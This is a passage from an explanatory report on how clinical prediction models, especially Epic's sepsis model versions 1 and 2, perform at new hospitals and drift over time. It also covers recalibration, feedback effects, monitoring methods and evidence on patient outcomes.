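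### Models that travelled well

Some models have kept their accuracy at new hospitals. One is Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model that Duke University's health system developed for its own hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, using 205,005 visits from 2020 and 2021. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at every site.

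As in the tests of version 2 of Epic's model, the many emergency patients who are not seriously ill raise the AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.18 and 0.25, so most alerts would be false at many thresholds. Still, results were similar at the four sites, and none resembled the hospitals where version 1 of Epic's model was close to chance.

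Models for quite different tasks have also worked well at new sites. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–based Automatic Detection Algorithm* reports that a neural network for detecting active tuberculosis in chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.988 in internal validation and between 0.977 and 1.000 on six external sets of images. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (2016) describes a model for blood clots in the deep veins, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The prevalence of clots and the mix of patients differed between the studies, yet on average the model predicted only 2% more clots than doctors found. The kidney failure risk equation uses age, sex and routine blood and urine tests to predict whether someone with chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a transplant. It has ranked patients well by risk in many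 countries, though researchers had to lower its baseline risk for use outside North America.

Most of these models rely on direct measurements of the patient's body rather than on staff decisions. Their outcomes also leave less room for local interpretation, since people broadly agree on what counts as dialysis or a clot. The results in a 2026 review, *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, fit this pattern. Several models based on brain scans kept their accuracy at a new hospital, even with a different scanner. The balanced accuracy of one model based on movement and handwriting fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when researchers tested it on people whose language was missing from its training data.

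Having few inputs probably helps too, because local habits then affect fewer of the measurements a model uses. *External validation of eight different models to predict sepsis mortality* (Hargovan, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 750 sepsis patients in three intensive care units. The best model for use four hours after admission had an AUROC of 0.80 and needed only a few routine measurements. At 24 hours the best was a general intensive care model, with an AUROC of 0.83, so a model designed for sepsis had no clear advantage even among sepsis patients.

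None of this gives a reliable rule. The pneumonia networks also used direct images of the body, but they still learned to recognize the hospital as well as features of the lungs. Sepsis Watch stayed accurate at Summa even though doctors dispute the definition of sepsis and the model uses the same kind of hospital records as Epic's. This may be because Duke built it better, because Summa's patients and record-keeping happened to resemble Duke's, or because emergency patients are easier to rank. Testing Sepsis Watch in the nine hospitals where Lyons and colleagues tested version 1 of Epic's model would help separate these explanations, but nobody has done so. Both models are narrow and both predict sepsis, so narrowness cannot explain the difference in their results.

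## How predictions go wrong over time

Any test of a model uses patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows, so a good result shows how well the model predicted past outcomes. The hospital then applies the model to later patients, often for years. Unless somebody updates it, its predicted risks usually drift away from the rates at which outcomes actually occur, which is called calibration drift.

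### Why a fixed formula falls behind

Suppose developers use data on operations from 2005 to build a model that predicts death after heart surgery. Its weights reflect how much old age or weak kidneys added to the risk, and its constant reflects how well surgeons and intensive care units did that year. Over the next ten years, better care saves patients who would have died in 2005. The model still predicts an 8% risk for a 75-year-old with weak kidneys, because no input records the improvement, but the real risk is now 4%.

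Changes in record-keeping can cause the same gap even when people's health stays the same. If a hospital starts recording diabetes more thoroughly, the data will include more mild cases, and the model will give them the same weight as severe ones. The definition of the outcome can also change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, gives the example of sepsis. In 2016, international experts replaced a definition based on signs of inflammation with one based on failing organs. The data behind version 1 of Epic's sepsis model ended in 2015, and the standard definition changed before the product reached hospitals.

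As with differences between hospitals, changes in the mix of patients harm predictions less when the model's inputs record them. Drift comes mainly from changes the inputs don't record, such as a new drug, or 80-year-olds who are fitter than 80-year-olds used to be.

### The recalibration equation

The simplest measure of drift is the observed-to-expected ratio. If a model predicts an average risk of death of 8% and 4% of patients die, the ratio is 4/8, or 0.5. To give each patient a corrected risk, statisticians use the recalibration equation:

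logit(p new) = a + b × logit(p old)

The logit of a risk is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In a logistic regression, it is the total, *z*. The intercept, *a*, moves every patient's logit up or down by the same amount. The slope, *b*, spreads the predictions out or pulls them closer together. A perfectly calibrated model needs no correction, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.

In the example, the logit of 8% is −2.44 and the logit of 4% is −3.18. With *b* left at 1, the intercept has to fall by about 0.74, which multiplies every patient's odds by 0.48.

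| Old predicted risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 8% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 32.4% |

Lowering the intercept by 0.74 cuts the highest risks by less than half, so if patients' risks vary widely, the intercept has to fall by slightly more than that to bring the average down to 4%.

This correction, like the one for prevalence, leaves the AUROC unchanged. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would therefore not have detected that the predictions had become twice as high as they should be, although its staff would have noticed more false alarms. With an alert threshold of 10%, patients right at the threshold would have produced about 19 false alarms per correct alert instead of nine.

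A slope other than 1 means the errors differ between high-risk and low-risk patients. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75%, and one of 10% becomes 25%. According to *Perioperative risk scores*, a model with such extreme predictions may still be reliable for patients at medium risk. The model's AUROC would not reveal the problem.

### Heart surgery and kidney injury

The best-known case of drift is EuroSCORE, a score for predicting death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and the actual death rate was 4.1%. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% but the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths had dropped from about 0.73 to 0.37. The AUROC stayed between 0.79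 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

The predicted risk rose because surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients. The score's inputs captured that change but not the reasons deaths fell. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that the death rate among patients in their eighties halved over 15 years, to 4.4%, while their average EuroSCORE stayed high. It attributes the fall to better anaesthesia and care around the operation, and suggests that patients may also have been fitter for their age. The two trends may be connected, since surgeons may have become more willing to operate on frail patients as care improved.

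Errors of this size can mislead both patients and managers. A patient who hears that the risk of death is 7.6% might refuse an operation they would accept at 2.8%. A hospital with typical patients and a death rate of 5% would appear to be doing better than expected, even though its rate is nearly twice the national average.

EuroSCORE has a very narrow task, and the outcome it predicts, death in hospital, leaves little room for dispute. Its predictions still drifted badly over time. A narrow task fixes which outcome a model predicts, but it doesn't stop patients' risk of that outcome from changing.

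Its replacement, EuroSCORE II, has been steadier. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (*Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, 2023) tested it on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands between 2013 and 2019. It overestimated the risk of death in every three-month period, with a ratio of observed to predicted deaths between 0.50 and 0.95, but the error did not grow over the seven years. The lowest calibration intercept was −0.81, close to the −0.74 in the example above. The calibration slope stayed near 1 and the AUROC averaged 0.86. Chance explains some of the variation, because each period had only about 103 deaths on average.

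This happened even though the patients changed considerably, with planned (non-urgent) operations falling from 75% of the total to 54%. Since the overestimate was there from the beginning, it may be due more to differences between countries than to changes over time. Developers built EuroSCORE II on patients from 43 countries, and Dutch patients may have had better care than the average patient in that group.

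The effect of time alone is easier to see in models of kidney injury, because researchers followed them from the year of their development data. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested each on admissions from the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury in hospital fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. That fall alone would lower the observed-to-expected ratio to about 0.8 if the average prediction stayed the same.

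How much a model drifted depended on its type. Overprediction grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports a similar pattern for the same seven methods when predicting death within 30 days of admission, except that one form of logistic regression, which uses a penalty to keep the weights small, held up about as well as the random forest.

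By contrast, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later patients, while the slopes of tree-based models fell to between 0.88 and 0.93. A hospital therefore cannot count on either a simple or a complex model to avoid drift.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Drift can also be sudden. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the number of alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first covid-19 case.

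| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Patients with an alert each day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

At the University of Michigan, nurses reported that there were too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first covid-19 patient.

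The researchers did not check which alerts were correct, so these figures do not show that the model became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This would raise the share of patients with alerts, but it could not raise the total number. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from patients sicker than those the hospitals usually saw, whether or not they had sepsis. Covid-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and organ failure, so many alerts may have identified people in danger. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial infections, and Wong and colleagues point out that it may not have suited patients with covid-19 even when an alert was accurate.

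Nobody could have discovered this risk by testing the model more carefully in 2019. Michigan kept the problem short because its nurses complained and someone had the authority to turn off the alerts.

### Drift studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly show, as older ones did, that ranking lasts longer than calibration. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, researchers built a model of severe tooth loss from the 2016 round of a US health survey and applied it, unchanged, to later rounds. By 2024 the AUROC had fallen only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, but the observed-to-expected ratio had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, so the model was overestimating risk. On a different national survey the ratio was 1.35, so the model underestimated risk there, and by more than it overestimated risk after eight years on the original survey.

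*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* helps explain why models tend to keep ranking patients well over time. It uses data from intensive care units in Silesia, in southern Poland, between 2010 and 2020. The researchers distinguish level drift, in which only the intercept needs correcting, from structural drift, in which the weights become wrong and developers must re-estimate them. Over the decade, 15 of the 37 links they examined between a patient's characteristics and death changed significantly, even after adjustment for other factors, which gave them reason to expect structural drift. But when they tested a model on later patients, it still ranked them well, its slope was close to 1, and only the intercept had changed. Some characteristics had become more strongly linked with death and others less, and these changes partly cancelled out.

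This is encouraging for anyone who maintains such a model, because correcting an intercept means estimating a single number. But the result comes from one registry, and changes that happened to cancel out in Silesia may add up elsewhere.

A much smaller study, *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, found both kinds of error after only a short interval. In 152 later patients, its model had an AUROC of 0.88, a calibration intercept of −1.23 and a calibration slope of 0.58. The inputs and the share of patients with the outcome had hardly changed, so drift may not be the cause. A low slope is also typical of overfitting, which would have been present from the start.

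Dutta and colleagues found no drift in version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham between 17 March and 31 August 2024. They had trained it on patients from the first five months of 2023, so its ranking of patients held up for at least 15 months after the training data ended. This is a real but limited success. The researchers looked for drift in the weekly AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, and neither directly measures calibration, which usually fails first. Their study also left out the winter, when respiratory infections are most common. Staff never saw the scores, so the model could not have changed anyone's treatment.

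### How a model in use spoils its own test

A model that helps doctors save patients can look badly calibrated afterward, and retraining it can then undo the benefit. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 50% risk of deteriorating, and its alerts prompt treatment that halves the risk. An audit would show that 25 patients deteriorated when the model predicted 50, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.5.

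This is the same ratio as in the surgery example, where care had improved for everyone, but here the model still correctly predicts what would happen without an alert. If the hospital retrains it on the new records, it will predict a 25% risk for the same kind of patient. With an alert threshold of 30%, these patients will no longer trigger an alert. Doctors will stop coming early, and 50 in 100 will deteriorate again. The next audit will show that the predictions are now too low, and retraining again will bring the alerts back.

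The same audit result can therefore call for different responses. The hospital should lower the predictions if care has improved regardless of the alert, but leave them alone if the alert caused the improvement. Records of predictions and outcomes are not enough to determine which happened.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how large this effect could become. They took patient records and scores from a published model with an AUROC of 0.86. They then altered the records as if clinicians had treated a share of the flagged patients who originally went untreated, and as if the treatment had prevented a share of their bad outcomes. As both shares approached 100%, the measured AUROC fell to 0.24, although the scores had not changed. It fell below 0.5 because treatment had prevented most of the bad outcomes among patients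 with high scores, so most of those that remained were among patients with low scores.

No hospital treats every flagged patient with complete success, so a fall to 0.24 is unrealistic. But the model will still look worse the more good its alerts do, and a hospital might switch off an alert that was saving lives.

Feedback can make a sepsis model look better, too. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 of Epic's model while its alerts were live. Sepsis remained as common as before at all four health systems, which suggests that the alerts were not preventing enough cases to distort the results. But the hospitals had previously used alerts from version 1, so the earlier rates were also subject to feedback. In addition, the study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a laboratory culture and given antibiotics. If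 an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient with failing organs, the patient can be recorded as having sepsis, and the alert will then count as correct.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

The feedback is more dangerous when doctors respond to a prediction of a poor outcome by withholding treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital treats only those whom a model predicts will live at least six months. The model correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a poor outlook. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped most.

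A hypothetical example shows what happens to the AUROC. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group but doubles it in the second.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
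| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

A calibration check would reveal the problem at first, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. If the hospital then retrained the model on these outcomes, the model would predict 20% and appear perfectly calibrated in the next audit, but patients would still be dying for lack of treatment.

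van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases are possible and show in simulations that they do not require extreme assumptions. They do not document a real hospital where this happened. They do mention prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer that doctors use for a similar purpose, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. For sepsis the danger is smaller, because an alert normally leads to more treatment. If treatment works, the AUROC should then fall as patients benefit.

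They also prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it did not change anyone's risk of the outcome. Either doctors treated patients as they had before, or their changes to treatment had no effect on that outcome. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, but this goes too far, because a model might correctly identify patients whom radiotherapy cannot help. Sparing those patients the treatment would spare them its side effects, while their survival would not change and the model would stay well calibrated. The proof also assumes a simplified setting in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Still, if a model is supposed to prevent deaths, steady calibration may be a sign that it isn't preventing any.

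### Monitoring and updating a model

#### Scheduled refits

The most familiar remedy is to refit the model at fixed intervals. If only the overall level of risk has drifted, the hospital can estimate a new intercept and keep the weights. If the weights are wrong too, refitting takes much more work. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality* (2026) refitted the score on 45,016 Dutch bypass operations and tested it on 16,374 Swedish ones. In Sweden, the new version was better calibrated than the original and ranked patients better. Some of the gain may come from the change of outcome, since the original was designed to predict death in hospital, not death within 120 days.

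Few hospitals have that much data. Van Dijk and colleagues wanted at least 100 deaths in each test period, and the 16 Dutch heart surgery centres together reached that number in about three months. An average centre alone would need nearly four years, so it could use a badly drifted score for a long time before it had enough deaths to measure the error well.

Refits also happen less often than they should. The project behind EuroSCORE published its first model in 1999 and did not recalibrate it until 2010. The project now acknowledges on its website that the second version also needs recalibrating, and asks hospitals to contribute data for a third. Updating a model at all may matter more than which statistical method is used. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites a comparison in which several ways of updating EuroSCORE brought similar improvements.

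The Paragon Health Institute, a US policy group, proposes testing products at lengthening intervals, so that unstable ones fail early and stable ones need less attention. This would save money where drift is gradual. But if a sepsis model had passed every test up to 2019, its next test would not have been due until long after the pandemic began. Davis and colleagues argue that models should be updated in response to rapid drift, not only on an annual or twice-yearly schedule.

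#### Drift alarms

An alarm can detect such periods sooner. A common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running total of the differences between predictions and outcomes and goes off when the total passes a limit. Small errors in the same direction add up, while random errors tend to cancel out. The hospital must choose the limit carefully. An ordinary statistical test run every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would produce two or three false alarms a year from a model that had not changed.

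A hospital can also monitor things it knows before learning which patients had sepsis, such as the number of alerts. In 2020, counting alerts would have revealed a problem within weeks, but not whether the alerts were wrong.

Feedback weakens alarms that rely on outcomes. Ansari and colleagues note that a CUSUM method designed to account for this feedback became less effective in simulations as clinicians trusted the model more. The method also shows only that calibration has changed, not by how much, so staff would still have to investigate before correcting anything.

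#### Withheld alerts

The most direct way to remove feedback is to withhold the alert for a small random group of patients. The model still scores them, but staff don't see the scores, so the hospital can measure how accurate the predictions are when nobody acts on them. It can also safely use these patients' records to retrain the model.

If the alerts work, patients who don't get them miss the benefit. Collecting enough cases also takes a long time. If a hospital withholds alerts for 5% of patients and 4% of patients develop sepsis, it needs 50,000 admissions to observe 100 cases in the group without alerts. Ansari and colleagues think the ethical objection to withholding an alert grows once it has become part of standard care. The objection is weakest when the alert is new and nobody knows whether it helps, so hospitals would do best to start withholding alerts at random on the first day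 of use.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases treatment prevented and adding them back in. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 25 of them deteriorate, along with 50 of the 900 it didn't flag. The measured PPV is 25% and the measured sensitivity is 25/75, or 33%. If separate evidence shows that the extra treatment prevented another 25 flagged patients from deteriorating, then 100 patients would have deteriorated without that treatment, and the model flagged 50 of them. Its PPV and sensitivity are both 50%.

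This method doesn't withhold alerts from anyone, and in simulations it recovered the true figures. But it depends on knowing how many cases the treatment prevented, which is hard to work out from hospital records because doctors treat the sickest patients most. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a sepsis alert that recalculates the score every 15 minutes.

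The rate of deterioration among patients without an alert needs no correction, as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. In the example, 50 of these 900 patients deteriorated, and this figure is the same whether or not the alerts helped the other 100. If the rate rises, something other than successful treatment has changed.

#### Randomized alerts

All these methods check whether the predictions are accurate. To find out whether the alert helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or wards receive the alerts and researchers compare their patients' outcomes with those of the remaining doctors or wards. Such a trial would have exposed the harm that the AUROC did not reveal in the radiotherapy example. Comparing deaths before and after a hospital introduces an alert is cheaper, but other improvements in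 care or a mild winter could explain the difference.

According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a randomised trial typically takes at least a year, and the model may be out of date by the end. This is a strong reason not to rely on one trial forever, but a weaker reason not to run one, because a hospital learns more from evidence that last year's version saved lives than from only an AUROC for this year's version.

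Most products have no plan for even the cheaper kinds of monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools.

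## Whether local tuning and testing solve the problem

People who favour narrow models can argue that version 1 of Epic's sepsis model failed because it was a poor product, and that a company can improve such a product without making it less narrow. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, learned from billing codes, and applied the same weights in every hospital. Version 2 learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients, a step called localization.

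### What localization changes

Version 2 replaces version 1's logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees. This method builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors in the earlier ones, and adds up their results. Tuttle and colleagues report that version 2 has 66 inputs, which Epic selected from 900 candidates.

Epic chooses the type of model, the inputs and the training settings. Hospital staff match each input to the right entry in the hospital's records, and the software then refits the trees to local patients. Dutta and colleagues used about 250,000 encounters for the refitting at Mass General Brigham.

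Refitting should remove some causes of poor performance at a new hospital. If the hospital measures lactate in everyone who arrives, refitting can stop the model from treating the test itself as a sign of danger. It can also adjust the model to the local rate of sepsis. But refitting cannot supply information that the records lack, and sepsis will still be hard to pick out among patients who are already very ill.

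### Version 2 in four health systems

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Andrew Wong, Danielle Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had retrained version 2 on their own records before switching on its alerts. Version 1 kept running in the background without alerting anyone, so both versions scored the same patients. Several of the researchers, including Wong, Singh and Lyons, had earlier published poor results for version 1, so they had no obvious reason to favor version 2.

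The table gives the results for version 2. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
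| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. When both versions caught 60% of cases, PPV was between 7% and 14% for version 1 and between 13% and 26% for version 2. With version 2, staff would therefore have assessed roughly half as many patients for each case found. The AUROC gap between the best and worst sites also shrank from 0.19 to 0.10.

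The independent results largely supported Epic's own figures. The company had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and the independent results were within or above that range everywhere except Michigan, where the AUROC was 0.82. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a video call with two Epic employees as the source of the company's figures. Dutta and colleagues took a slightly different range from Epic's customer website.

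Version 2 also performed well before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, which version 1 had failed to do at Michigan. When the researchers used only scores issued before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, its score typically reached the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the site.

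The comparison may somewhat favor version 2. Only version 2's alerts were live, so only they could prompt the orders that the study counted as evidence of sepsis. The study also used the definition of sepsis that version 2 was trained to predict, while version 1 was trained on a different one. These advantages are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 when Dutta and colleagues tested it without showing anyone its scores.

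### What tuning did not fix

Most alerts are still false. At a PPV of 13% to 26%, there are about three to seven false alarms for every correct alert, even counting each patient only once per stay. Staff who responded every time a score passed the threshold would do so 21 to 35 times for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV stayed low.

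A higher threshold would not solve this. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at the highest thresholds, which few patients reached. Dutta and colleagues also found that calibration was relatively poor after local training. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so a doctor cannot judge a patient's risk from the score alone.

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than OHSU, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

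#### The threshold

The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, even though both had tuned the model. Some of this spread is unavoidable, because a hospital whose septic patients have less obvious signs has to set a lower threshold to catch the same share of them. But the spread means one hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites, though with more false alarms at those three than the table shows.

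The best threshold can also differ within a hospital. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the best balance was at 18, a threshold that would still trigger alerts for 36% of them.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned model at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals and found that its performance differed greatly by age. At a threshold of 25, the alert caught about a third of the sepsis cases in patients under 34 and flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. Among patients over 69, it caught two thirds of the cases but also flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis. Setting a different threshold for each age group might help, but a hospital would need enough cases in each group to choose them.

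#### Patients who get no usable score

Version 2 depends heavily on a complete blood count, a common test that includes the number of white blood cells. Epic found that first-hour scores varied too much when this result was missing, and advised the researchers to discard those scores. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases.

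If these patients count as missed, the alert's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at OHSU and 54% at Emory. Many of them were probably visibly ill when they arrived, so they may have been treated anyway, and an alert might have added little. But a manager who read only that the alert catches 60% of cases would overestimate how many it can find.

Retraining cannot solve this problem, because the missing blood test results do not exist yet. The hospital would have to draw and analyse blood faster. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that how quickly hospitals can do this varies with their staff routines, number of patients and access to a laboratory.

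#### The sickest patients

The model did worse at Michigan and OHSU, whose data came only from large specialist hospitals, than at Emory and MetroHealth. Sepsis also tended to begin later in the stay at Michigan and OHSU, where fewer than half of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth. The researchers think the model is better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than infections they develop in hospital, which are often harder to distinguish from their other illnesses.

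The results from Mass General Brigham fit this explanation. The tuned model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Lyons and colleagues had found a similar pattern when comparing version 1 across hospitals. The pattern persisted with both a new model and local training, so its cause is probably the patients more than the software.

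### How much of the improvement came from tuning

All four health systems in the 2026 comparison had tuned version 2, so the study cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of a better basic model. If the basic model accounts for most of the improvement, hospitals that lack the data or staff for tuning could get most of the benefit by installing version 2 as supplied.

Encouragingly, the untuned model had an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts, higher than those of the tuned versions at Michigan and OHSU. That would be hard to explain if local training accounted for nearly all of the improvement over version 1.

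Tuning may still have helped. Mass General Brigham and Tufts are both in Massachusetts and had similar sepsis rates, at 2.9% and 3.3% of encounters. When the tuned model caught 60% of cases at Mass General Brigham, its PPV was 20%. The untuned model caught 62% at Tufts with a PPV of 14.5%. At these rates, the tuned alert flagged about 7% of patients without sepsis and the untuned one about 12%. That difference would save staff a lot of time, but tuning may not be the reason for it, because the two studies measured organ failure differently and used different rules for which scores to count.

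Currey and Tarabichi's 2025 study, in which version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90, adds less evidence than it first seems to. Both researchers work at MetroHealth, which tuned version 2 before using it, so the study probably tested a tuned model. Some of its patients may also be in the later comparison. All 35,076 visits were to an emergency department, where ranking patients is easier. The Tufts study also included people already in hospital, so 0.90 is not clearly better than the 0.86 at Tufts.

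A hospital could settle the question by running the tuned and untuned versions silently on the same patients. None of these studies did so.

### Whether patients did better

Neither Wong, Currey and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether version 2 reduced deaths or improved other outcomes, so the evidence on benefit comes mostly from other sepsis alerts, including version 1.

#### Faster treatment

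The best evidence that an Epic alert can help patients comes from a randomised trial of the old version. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, studied 598 patients in MetroHealth's emergency department between August and December 2019. They randomly assigned patients to usual care with or without an alert, which appeared as a flag in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. MetroHealth says the alert used Epic's AI, which in 2019 can only have been version 1.

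Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The alert did not lead to more use of antibiotics or intravenous fluids overall, though false alarms might be expected to increase both.

This was one small trial in one hospital, and the difference in antibiotic timing was only just statistically significant. It tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so nobody knows whether the flag alone would have worked. But the random assignment rules out the other explanations that weaken before-and-after studies. A model with a modest AUROC can evidently be useful if its alert reaches someone who can get the drugs to the patient. Tarabichi similarly pointed out that the critical studies of Epic's score had tested it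 in isolation, whereas a hospital uses it as part of a team's response.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a second trial at a large Thai hospital that randomised groups of patients instead of individuals. With a machine-learning alert, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The model's AUROC was 0.93, far above the figures for version 1, but the hospital was already treating patients quickly, so there was less time to save.

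#### Fewer deaths

Studies that report fewer deaths have mostly had weaker designs. One of the most careful of these studies examined COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego. To guard against dataset shift, the model labels a case "indeterminate" instead of estimating risk when the patient's data look too different from its training data. Its developers had previously reported that this reduced false alarms by 75%.

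*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients seen in two emergency departments before the model's alert went live with 1,152 seen in the five months afterward. Nurses received fewer than two alerts each per month on average, and in more than half of cases they replied that they would notify a doctor immediately. After the alert went live, 53% of patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, compared with an expected 48%.

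The death rate after the alert went live was 9.5%. A statistical model based on earlier trends and the patients' characteristics had forecast a rate of 11.4% if there were no alert. The researchers estimate from this difference of 1.9 percentage points that 22 more patients survived.

Much of that estimate depends on the forecast. The death rate averaged 10.3% before the alert, so the actual fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from a forecast increase that did not occur. An increase was plausible, since the five months ran from December to April and the earlier average covered all seasons, but the study had no group of patients without the alert over the same months to check the forecast against. The reduction was also statistically significant in only one of the two departments, the one at a hospital that mainly serves poorer patients, and not in the one at the university's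 specialist hospital. Boussina and colleagues did not examine whether false alarms harmed patients without sepsis.

The study of another model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), was much larger. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to Boussina and colleagues, patients died less often, had less organ failure and had shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have confirmed more when the ward was quiet or the infection was obvious. Those patients might have done better even without an alert.

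Combining many studies does not remove such problems. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts. But staff watching for sepsis may record more mild cases. This objection to the Prisma Health study applies to any comparison that identifies sepsis from what staff recorded or ordered.

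#### A simple rule in a large trial

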